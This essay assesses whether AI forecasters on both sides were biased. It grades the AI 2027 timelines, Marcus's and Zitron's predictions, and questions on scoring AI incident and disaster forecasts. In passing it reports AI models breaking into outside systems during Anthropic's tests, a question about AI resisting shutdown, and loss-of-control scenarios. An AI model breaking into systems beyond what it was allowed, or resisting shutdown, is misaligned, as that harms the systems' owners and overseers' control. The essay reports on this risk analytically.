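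The gap between the scenario's dates and the forecasters' own medians is large enough to change the conclusion. In the scenario, superhuman coding arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Lifland's median was 2030, or about 63 months after publication. If progress is steady, his median implied about 37% of the scenario's pace, so a measured 65% would mean that he had underestimated progress. Kokotajlo's median for the explosive phase of AI development was 2028, a year after the scenario's date, which implied a pace of about 70%, very close to the February grade.

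These figures are rough, because a forecaster might expect AI to keep up with the scenario at first and run into obstacles later. But they show that AI falling behind the scenario is weak evidence that its authors' beliefs were biased toward fast progress. It is better evidence of a problem with how they presented those beliefs. They gave the public a detailed story that was faster than their median forecasts and put the year in the title. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers then compared the year they had earlier considered most likely with a new median, which exaggerated how much they had changed their minds.

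### Later in 2025, sooner in 2026

The authors changed their minds, first in one direction and then in the other. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also forecast an earlier milestone, the automated coder, which is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

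| Date of the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

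In the nine months to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The passage of time could account for at most nine months of each shift, and the rest was a correction. Lifland attributes part of it to mistakes in their forecasting model and part to an experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them.

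The medians then moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that new models had continued a fast trend in time horizons, and they now thought the horizon was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. This last change is a judgment about what an automated coder requires, and no resolved forecast can check it yet. The August medians come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that they may have chosen the model's inputs with an unconscious bias toward their existing views.

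These revisions went both ways, whereas a group that consistently overpredicted AI progress would keep pushing its dates back. The pattern is closer to what one would expect from people responding to news, though perhaps too strongly. Lifland's earlier forecasts moved steadily toward sooner dates, which is consistent with underestimating AI progress. His median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in 2022, 2038 at the start of 2024 and 2032 by the end of that year.

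The date Lifland gave in 2021 was late partly because he assumed that people who work on AI safety are biased toward short timelines, and he discounted their views. In July 2022 he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks that also surprised the forecasters in the 2022 tournament. His suspicion of bias may have been reasonable, but nobody had measured the bias, so he couldn't know how much to discount their views.

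Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts again in November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had investigated Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with AI itself responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that this puts the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the scenario, covering about 24 months of its timeline in 19 months, a pace of roughly 125%. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November.

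This same part of the scenario had received the lowest multiplier in February. The new estimate is uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the old rate. It also concerns a single company, and Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the report. But if the estimate is roughly right, the authors overestimated the speedup in 2025 and underestimated it in 2026.

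The authors now all think that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Suppose a skeptic says 1%. If AGI arrives before 2028, the result will favor the authors by a ratio of between 35 to 1 and 65 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favor the skeptic by a ratio of between about 1.5 to 1 and 2.8 to 1. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, so a pause would give neither side a result.

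### Two forecasters who checked their own records

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who considers humanity "utterly unprepared" for what AI might do, came third in the AI Digest survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated scores on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion, a little over half the actual figure, and overestimated public concern. Her errors on revenue and public concern match those of the median forecaster, but she overestimated benchmark scores more often.

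Cotra made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. She gave five tasks about an 80% chance and five harder ones about a 20% chance. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) reported that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. She delegated much of the grading to two AI models but overruled them in some places.

By August, AI had clearly done two of the five tasks Cotra considered likely, playing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, writing a simple interactive story. It had arguably done one of the five she considered unlikely, producing publishable mathematics, but was still far from being able to organize a wedding. This count was consistent with her probabilities, which implied four successes from the first group and one from the second by the end of December.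 They will look too cautious only if AI does several more of the tasks by then. There is clearer evidence that her numerical forecast was too cautious. She expected the longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and METR had already reported up to 27 hours in November.

Cotra has since become more worried about the speed of AI progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, in work she did not contribute to, would lead to superintelligence within a year if it compounded. In January she had put the chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%, and the chance of an unrecoverable loss of control over AI at 0.5%. If neither happens by the end of the year, that will be only weak evidence against her forecasts.

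Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI safety at Redwood Research, also erred in both directions. Early in 2025 he saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but well short of the fast case. He had never called that case likely, so it counts only mildly against him. His 2026 error was a clearer one, and it was an underestimate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that he had expected time horizons on software tasks with easily checked results to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long.

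### Whether different graders agree

The forecasters themselves or people close to them did most of the grading so far. *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, offers a rough check because several outsiders have graded it. Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Much of his argument concerns competition with China and the theft of AI secrets, so he may not be representative of people who fear extinction, and his essay is more useful for comparing graders.

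*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions, finding three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. It also draws on an evaluation that Jamie Harris published in March 2026. Both evaluations find that Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was too high. He had sketched annualized revenue of about $100 billion by mid-2026. Harris's most generous figure was about $60 billion, and the scorecard cites spring reports that put OpenAI and Anthropic at about $45 billion combined. Both also find that AI met Aschenbrenner's benchmark expectations but didn't make the shocking leap he had described.

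That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two evaluations are not independent. The scorecard began as a comment on Harris's evaluation and cites it as evidence on both of those points, and both graders relied heavily on Anthropic's model Claude for research. The scorecard's author also runs a website that tracks the grades and discloses an interest in attracting readers to it.

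The scorecard's only "wrong" verdict was the most disputed. Aschenbrenner had expected freely available AI models to fade as the leading companies kept their methods secret. According to the scorecard, the best Chinese models were only three to six months behind by mid-2026. A reader replied that these models were still far behind and that investors clearly believe the leading companies have an advantage. The scorecard's author conceded that the prediction would hold if it meant only that the very best models stay secret, but had graded the broader claim because Aschenbrenner's policy advice depends on it.

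Graders can agree on the facts and still disagree about a verdict, because they must decide what the forecaster meant. The verdicts also don't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. In the prediction graded "wrong", Aschenbrenner underestimated how quickly freely available models would improve. One of his "on track" predictions, about how much companies would invest in AI, was also too low. His revenue forecast, which the scorecard doesn't grade, was too high.

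## Do prominent AI skeptics underpredict AI progress?

The best-known skeptics have mostly been too pessimistic about the AI business, and one, Ed Zitron, has also been far too pessimistic about what AI can do. But these critics doubt AI's abilities or its economics, so their errors are weak evidence about people who think a catastrophe is unlikely. Marcus, for example, dismisses extinction by 2030, but he predicted in December 2022 that chatbots would contribute to deaths, and he thought a large AI-assisted cyberattack was possible in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor do argue against fears of catastrophe, but they reject the label "AI skeptics" and expect AI to matter as much as electricity did.

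### Sixteen out of seventeen

At the start of 2025, Marcus made 17 high-confidence, six medium-confidence and two low-confidence forecasts in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*. A year later, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence forecasts as correct.

Most of the predictions were safe. He predicted that AI would still make things up, that copyright lawsuits would continue, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. Nearly all the others said that some problem of 2024 would persist or that some dramatic change would not arrive within twelve months. Someone who mechanically predicted no change would have scored about as well. If "high confidence" means 90%, he should have expected about 15 correct predictions, so he was well calibrated, but a list like this is a poor test for bias.

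A few predictions were riskier. Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025, and Marcus said it wouldn't be. He also said that by the end of 2025 no system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Jessica Taylor marked that prediction correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of graded forecasts, and thought AI could perhaps do one of the ten tasks.

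Marcus's less confident predictions are more revealing. He predicted with medium confidence that 2025 "could well be" the year when AI companies' valuations started to fall, but OpenAI's rose steeply. He had low confidence in what may have been his most useful forecast, that new models might become good at tasks for which companies could generate high-quality practice data, while improving only slightly elsewhere. METR later found something close to this.

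Reviewing 2024, Marcus wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another big funding round, and it raised one at a valuation above $150 billion. He also conceded that AI-generated misinformation had done less damage than he had feared.

### Turning a prediction upside down

Marcus had also claimed that all seven of his predictions for 2024 were correct, and he asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka wrote out the opposite of each prediction and asked which version fitted the year better.

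One of Marcus's predictions was that there would be seven to ten models at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. Habryka counted more than 20, from over ten companies, using Epoch AI's list of models trained with similar amounts of computing power. He scored the prediction 0.35 out of 1 because it was false as stated but had some truth to it.

Another prediction was "no massive advance", which Marcus had explained as meaning no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. Habryka gave it zero because he thought the opposite described 2024 better. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out that year. Marcus objected that he had chosen GPT-5 as the measure when nearly everybody thought it was imminent, and that it hadn't appeared. He has a good case on this point, since a prediction market in January 2024 put the chance of GPT-5 arriving before 2025 at 76%. He beat the market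 on the literal question, although the year's progress came from a different kind of model.

Habryka's total was 3.25 out of 7, though he said someone could argue for 4. He is not a neutral grader, since many people on LessWrong fear an AI catastrophe. Some LessWrong readers sided with Marcus.

Inverting predictions is a good way to expose those that could hardly have failed. It doesn't measure bias, because the opposite of "seven to ten" includes both fewer than seven and more than ten. Measuring bias requires recording the direction of each miss. Habryka gave four of the seven predictions less than half a point, and by his account reality exceeded all four, with more models, a bigger advance, faster corporate adoption and higher profits than Marcus predicted. The miss on profits is doubtful, because Habryka included the chipmaker Nvidia's profits and Marcus had meant the companies that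 build models. By Marcus's own grading there were no misses, so there were no errors to check for bias.

### A dataset of 2,218 claims

One way to avoid choosing which predictions to grade is to grade all of a skeptic's testable claims. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt (2026) used Claude and ChatGPT to analyze 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. The models graded each claim against the evidence as of March 2, 2026.

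Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked. He did best on specific technical faults, especially security weaknesses. His warnings of a financial crash did badly, as one reader pointed out in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage. In his own review of 2024, Marcus likewise defended his technical claims but conceded that he had been wrong about investors.

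In that discussion, the dataset's creator explained that the headline figures come from Claude's judgment alone, without a published table of the evidence behind each verdict. ChatGPT provided a more conservative check, using AI companies' own documents on 164 themes. The two models agreed on the main groups of claims but not on borderline ones. No human verified the verdicts. The creator conceded that having language models grade claims about language models is circular, and had no remedy except to invite spot checks. One reader replied that this left others to do the work the creator had skipped.

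Even perfect grading would leave two problems. Many of the claims describe AI as it was when Marcus wrote, and a person can describe today's faults accurately while badly underestimating next year's models. Marcus also repeats himself. If the 2,218 claims cover the same 164 themes, there are about 14 for each, and a grader who counts "AI still makes things up" 14 times learns no more than from counting it once. Another reader noted that the dataset grades each claim separately, so a true observation about an error counts in Marcus's favor even where he used it to support a false conclusion.

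### Marcus's predictions for 2026

| Prediction | Events by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No artificial general intelligence in 2026 or 2027 | Even the *AI 2027* authors don't think it has arrived | Right so far |
| Humanoid home robots will be "all demo and very little product" | He set no number of robots to check against | Unclear |
| More work on alternatives to pure language models | He set no measure | Unclear |
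| People will remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble | Technology stocks reached a record in October 2026, then fell | Peak came later than he said |
| The backlash grows, and AI becomes a midterm election issue | Investors worried that the election result would slow data center construction | Probably right |
| Fewer of these will be right than in 2025 | Depends on the rest | Open |

The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reported that on November 5 the Nasdaq index was about 12% below its October record. Marcus had hedged by adding that valuations might rise before they fell. If the slide continues, he can claim to have predicted it, but an investor who sold at the end of 2025 would have missed ten months of gains. The election evidence, from Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), shows only that investors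 thought the vote mattered for AI.

Apart from whether AI would match people at everything, none of the six predictions on Marcus's list covers how well it would do at intellectual tasks. In the same year, AI produced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours. The list gave readers no warning of either, yet it contains no error that a scorer could count. On September 2, six days before the proof came out, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that there were still "a zillion things" that smart people can usually do and machines struggle with, which may well be true but isn't a forecast.

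### Zitron and the dying companies

Zitron does make claims that can be proven wrong. According to a *Wired* profile quoted in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026), he runs a small public relations firm and writes a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers. He argues that generative AI has little use and is not economically viable.

The programmer Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, reviewed his forecasts in 2026 and worked through one in detail. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu set this beside Meta's results:

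| Period | Revenue | Growth | Operating profit | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $135 billion | 16% | $47 billion | 62% |
| 2024 | $165 billion | 22% | $69 billion | 48% |
| 2025 | $201 billion | 22% | $83 billion | 20% |
| First half of 2026 | $117 billion | 30% | $42 billion | 10% |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Microsoft also grew quickly. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet's revenue rose 23% and Microsoft's rose 18%. Luu argues that Zitron's argument about Meta was bad even if the company later declines. Zitron relied on an outside estimate that Facebook was losing users, while Meta's own figures generally showed its products gaining them. He also blamed an executive for ruining Google's search engine, but even if that were true, Google could have kept growing through YouTube and its cloud business.

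Luu distinguishes between a forecaster's results and reasoning, since someone can reason well and be unlucky, or be right every time for bad reasons. The reasoning matters for detecting bias because it helps predict whether the misses will continue. Zitron said that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job, and Gemini reached 750 million. But he had also said that Google was desperate enough to push AI into all its products, which would have let it reach almost any number of Gemini users it liked. Someone who holds both views probably isn't basing forecasts on a model of how Google works, so there is little reason to expect the next forecast to be better.

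Zitron has also underestimated AI capabilities more than once. The forum commenter simianwords, who collects his predictions, quotes him as seeing "no signs" in 2024 that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could do significantly more than it already did. In December 2024 he said that generative AI products had been stuck for over a year, and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier. According to Luu, he admitted to limited improvement in mid-2026. Arithmetic errors also lowered his estimate of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found that a spreadsheet behind the estimate counted two autumn months as one and left out other days. Zitron kept erring low after his earlier errors had become obvious, so this looks like bias rather than bad luck.

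Luu's selection of predictions was reasonable but not random. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list without steering it toward hits or misses, read the original posts, and dropped predictions that could not be checked or were almost certain to come true. One dropped prediction was that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. A Reddit user had counted it as a failed prediction of collapse, but Luu pointed out that OpenAI did raise the money. Luu does not work for an AI company and has no investments in AI beyond index funds and some small stakes in startups. However, Luu clearly finds Zitron exasperating and expects the review to contain errors.

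Luu's rule of dropping near-certain predictions makes sense, but it means Zitron's score isn't comparable to Marcus's. Few of Marcus's 17 high-confidence predictions would remain under the same rule.

### What "AI as Normal Technology" predicted

Narayanan and Kapoor's central prediction, in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is that AI's transformative effects will take decades because adoption will be slow. They described what they considered the median outcome but didn't attach probabilities.

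They explained why in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that detailed scenarios of the future make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. In their view, the outcome depends heavily on what people and institutions choose to do. They also think observers are bad at measuring even the present, so many forecasts could never resolve. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will be much like 2025. They add that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their thesis, since they never expected capabilities to stall. This position is consistent, but it rules out using most of the evidence that forecasters have collected so far.

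Narayanan and Kapoor made one clear prediction about capabilities, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, checked it in July 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the latest Metaculus Cup, which was open to both humans and AIs, humans came first and second and an AI came third. Alexander concluded that the best humans and the best AIs were too close to rank, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and humans slightly ahead elsewhere. He usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but he has found nothing that decisively refutes this prediction and expects a decisive answer within two years.

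Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes even the Forecasting Research Institute's claim of parity. The institute compared new AI models with superforecasters who had worked largely alone in July 2024, and teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment also points out that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so it may have been copying. The prediction stands for now, but because it has no deadline, it could be disproved at any time and can never be conclusively confirmed. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted human parity in persuading people to act against their own interests, which is harder to test because a realistic experiment would require persuading people to harm themselves.

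The evidence on slow adoption is mixed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, when 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of the business. Those firms employed 32% of workers, and 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Firms expected the share using AI to reach 22% within six months. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) put that share at about a quarter in December, close to the pace firms expected. Narayanan makes a similar point with older figures in slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

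Revenue looks much less normal. Todd reported annualized revenue of $65 billion for the largest AI company, more than twice the combined figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. That is still only about 0.2% of the size of the US economy, but four more doublings would take it past $1 trillion, and if those took four years, it would be hard to call adoption slow. Both sides can find support in the current figures because Narayanan and Kapoor never said how much revenue or use would contradict their thesis. Without that number, we can't tell whether they predicted too little or too much.

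The AI Futures Project cites doctors who already use ChatGPT as evidence against slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of this use is mundane, such as transcribing notes. In the survey they cite, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. The two sides disagree about the past and about which uses count.

The guide's claim that AI developers are nowhere near recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that do the same in turn, has held up less well. The guide says in a footnote that its thesis is more likely to be wrong if they get there. Fourteen months later, METR estimated that AI was responsible for most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. "Nowhere near" now looks like an underestimate of how close developers were, although this isn't full self-improvement.

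### Missed predictions on the other side

AI's promoters have also made many failed predictions. Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 failed, and in August 2026 he made a differently worded one, that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor graded this false "in the relevant sense", arguing that counting lines of code is a poor measure, so a more literal grader might have graded it more favorably.

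AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists both as misses. It also counts as misses OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. The site's only hit among five settled forecasts is the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal. Hinton, Musk and Amodei have all warned of catastrophe from AI, so anyone who judges the skeptical camp by Zitron's misses would also have to judge the concerned camp by theirs.

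Of the 12 forecasts about 2025 that Taylor graded, nine overpredicted progress and only one, Taylor's own, underpredicted it. But some of the nine were close on timing. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and OpenAI's proof came a little over eight months after the year ended. Grading this forecast simply as "false" makes it look as bad as Musk's. Todd's rule of thumb allows for such delays by treating "six months" in a company leader's forecast as six to 18 months.

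### Picking people for their fame

Taylor warns that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI, so a collection of such predictions will mostly contain overestimates. Fame similarly selects for extreme predictions, both low and high. Suppose 1,000 commentators forecast next year's AI revenue, and their errors follow a bell curve centered on zero. If the ten lowest become known as "the skeptics" and the ten highest as "the optimists", the skeptics will on average be about 2.7 standard deviations too low, and the optimists will be too high by the same amount. A critic of either side could then find a large bias on that side, even though the 1,000 commentators as a group are unbiased.

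Luu quotes a plausible explanation for the public's choice from the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who argues that people who take clear positions and express no doubt attract the largest followings, and that the attention then pushes them further toward the extreme. Luu found Zitron's optimistic counterpart in the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers cite an accuracy of 86% for predictions that Luu scored at 7%.

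A run of misses by one famous person can still be good evidence about that person, as it is with Zitron. Drawing conclusions about a whole camp requires choosing people in a way that doesn't depend on how extreme they are. Luu took the names for an earlier review of futurists from a Wikipedia list, which avoided hand-picking easy targets, although everyone on the list was well known. A reader of Taylor's collection proposed gathering every casual prediction by the hundred most influential AI commentators and grading them automatically. That would stop critics from choosing the worst quotations, but the commentators would still be selected for having a large audience. The Forecasting Research Institute's panels have less of this problem because most of their members are not famous for their views on AI.

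## Can forecasts of AI incidents and harm be scored?

Most of the forecasts scored so far concern AI's capabilities, revenue or number of users. The camps disagree mainly about harm, and neither has a record of forecasts about harm that can be scored. Most of the resolved questions about AI disasters concerned rare events that didn't happen, which is consistent with almost any low forecast. AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, but the clearest advance forecast of that came from about 15 Metaculus users, not from either camp.

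### Counting incidents

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether anyone has to be harmed, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports and volunteers' submissions, includes events that nearly caused harm. The definitions used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union's AI Act require actual harm. California's law on advanced AI counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in that injured nobody could therefore count as an incident in the database but not as a loss of control under California law.

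Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. In 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. The incidents took place over seven runs, and the models attacked the same target in four of those runs. A forecast of "at least five incidents" would be wrong by Anthropic's count but right if each run counted as an incident.

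*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) says that even a careful count of incidents mixes together how readily people report them, how much people use AI, and how often each use does harm. In one case study, a language model searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But a few of the 2025 entries covered many cases each, so the estimated number of cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

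Public attention can raise or lower the number of reported incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that interest in AI produces more reports, while incidents that have become routine may get less coverage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses Google search data to estimate how much of a rise in reports comes from attention. Severity is also hard to grade. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

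Forecasts of incident counts are easy to score, but they reveal little about danger. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) asked how many healthcare cases the OECD would record from February to May 2026, after 59 in the same months of 2024 and 103 in 2025. Forecasters gave a 72.5% chance to a total between 105 and 134. *AI Incident Forecasting* used statistical models to predict that recorded incidents of all kinds could increase six- to elevenfold in five years, or 43–62% a year. If AI use grows faster than that, the prediction could come true even as each use becomes safer.

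### Disasters that did not happen

Several dated questions about AI disasters have resolved. Metaculus' *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023) and *Will a stock exchange halt trading for >24 hours* (2023) were about damage widely blamed on AI. Three others were about cyberattacks that use AI or that AI carries out itself: *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023); *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024); and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025).

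| Event | Deadline | Final forecast | Forecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure disaster from an AI cyberattack | End of 2024 | 0.5% | 82 | Did not happen |
| Stock exchange closed for over a day because of AI | End of 2024 | 0.3% | 73 | Did not happen |
| Major cyberattack that relies on language models | End of 2024 | 0.4% | 132 | Did not happen |
| AI reported to have broken into another system independently | End of 2024 | 5% | 29 | Did not happen |
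| State cyberattack using AI disrupts critical infrastructure | End of June 2026 | 4% | 67 | Did not happen |

These forecasts scored very well, but the scores barely distinguish a calm forecaster from a worried one. If the questions were independent, the crowds' probabilities imply a 90% chance that none of the five events would happen. Someone who gave each event five times the probability would have put that chance at 56%. None of them happened, which favors the crowds by only 1.6 to 1. The Metaculus forecasts were also easy. The 5% question, for example, opened and closed within a day, with about three weeks of 2024 left.

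The RAND question's rules exclude attacks that defenders blocked, attacks by criminals without ties to a state, and pure espionage. They would therefore have excluded a repeat of the Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which AI did 80–90% of the work.

On Manifold, a prediction market, the person who writes a question usually decides the answer. *Will an AI system be known to have resisted shutdown* resolved "No" for 2024 based on its author's best judgment, and *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?* also resolved "No". For *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, the question's author planned to void any year that had only borderline events, which would discard the cases the camps are most likely to argue about. In the comments on *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, a trader doubted that anyone could ever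 show that AI was "directly and unambiguously" responsible.

Forecasts of larger disasters will take much longer to resolve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, which implies only about a 15% chance of one by then.

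One of the institute's forecasts can be checked sooner. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expects $25 billion if AI progresses slowly through 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. The total includes fraud that doesn't involve AI, and nobody will know which forecast applies until 2030. Still, a total far below $25 billion or far above $31 billion would show that both forecasts were wrong.

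### Did the dangers in *AI 2027* come early?

An independent tracker, run by someone who works on AI transformation, divides *AI 2027* into 53 predictions. After about a year, it listed 14 as confirmed, ten as on track, three as ahead of schedule, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable.

The tracker's creator concluded that most capability predictions were running late, while those about safety, security and governance were on time or early. If that were right, someone could have overestimated AI progress and still underestimated the danger.

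The evidence for this pattern is thin. Only seven predictions have a status that marks them as early or late. Even if all three early ones concerned risks and all four late ones concerned capabilities, there would be a 1 in 35 chance of that split occurring at random. That would be decent evidence if the creator had proposed the pattern in advance, but the creator noticed it in the results. The "confirmed" status also doesn't show whether a prediction came true on time. For example, the creator considers one of the scenario's benchmark targets basically confirmed, although AI reached it late.

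The predictions the creator highlights as coming true early don't fit the pattern well either. One is about a capability, though a dangerous one. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before a model in the scenario did. The other is about politics, specifically relations between the US Defense Department and AI companies. When a reader asked about the claim, the creator conceded that some benchmark and revenue predictions were on time or early, and said the most important one still lagging was AI's speedup of AI research. METR later estimated that the speedup at Anthropic was ahead of the scenario.

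*AI 2027 vs. Reality* also finds that alignment problems came first, but it counts laboratory test results as events from the scenario. FutureSearch's endorsement is more impressive because its forecasters had expected slower progress than the scenario's authors. A year later, the forecasters wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. But that judgment covers the whole scenario and doesn't show that the risks came first.

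The tracker's grading is also open to question. AI agents gather the evidence and draft the updates, and the creator, who hopes to create a sense of urgency about safety, approves each change of status. The scenario gave dates in advance, but no probability for each event. Even a perfect tracker could therefore show which events came early, but not how unlikely the authors had thought that was.

### Warnings that may prevent the harm

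Suppose someone warns of a disaster, people take precautions, and the disaster doesn't happen. The person who warned them can claim that the warning worked, and a skeptic can call it a false alarm. If the person would also have claimed success had the disaster happened, they can never be wrong. Skeptics can similarly excuse their own forecasts by blaming careless operators whenever AI does harm, and so keep their low estimate of the danger from AI itself.

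A quiet year, one without serious disruption, is weaker evidence against a warning if precautions worked well. Suppose that without precautions, a real danger would cause serious disruption 80% of the time, while disruption would follow a false alarm only 2% of the time. A quiet year would then favor the false alarm by 4.9 to 1 (0.98/0.2). If precautions prevent half of the disruption, the ratio falls to 1.6 to 1, and if they prevent 90% of it, to about 1.1 to 1. Someone who believes precautions are very effective can therefore dismiss almost any quiet year as evidence against the warning.

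If precautions prevented the harm that a forecaster warned about, others should be able to find evidence of it. There should be many serious attempts that the precautions stopped, more harm in places that didn't take them, and a rise in harm when they lapse. If attempts were rare, or if places without the precautions saw just as little harm, the warning was probably a false alarm. Forecasters can make the check easier by publishing two probabilities beforehand, one assuming a particular precaution and one assuming that nobody acts. Only one of the two will resolve, but the forecaster can't switch between them afterward. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists already reason this way about the largest disasters, expecting smaller ones to lead to protective rules first.

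### Election propaganda

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. The Munich Security Conference reports that the forum also ranked AI-generated misinformation and disinformation as the second most likely cause of a global crisis that year. Neither ranking gives a probability that could be scored, and the forum doesn't belong to either camp.

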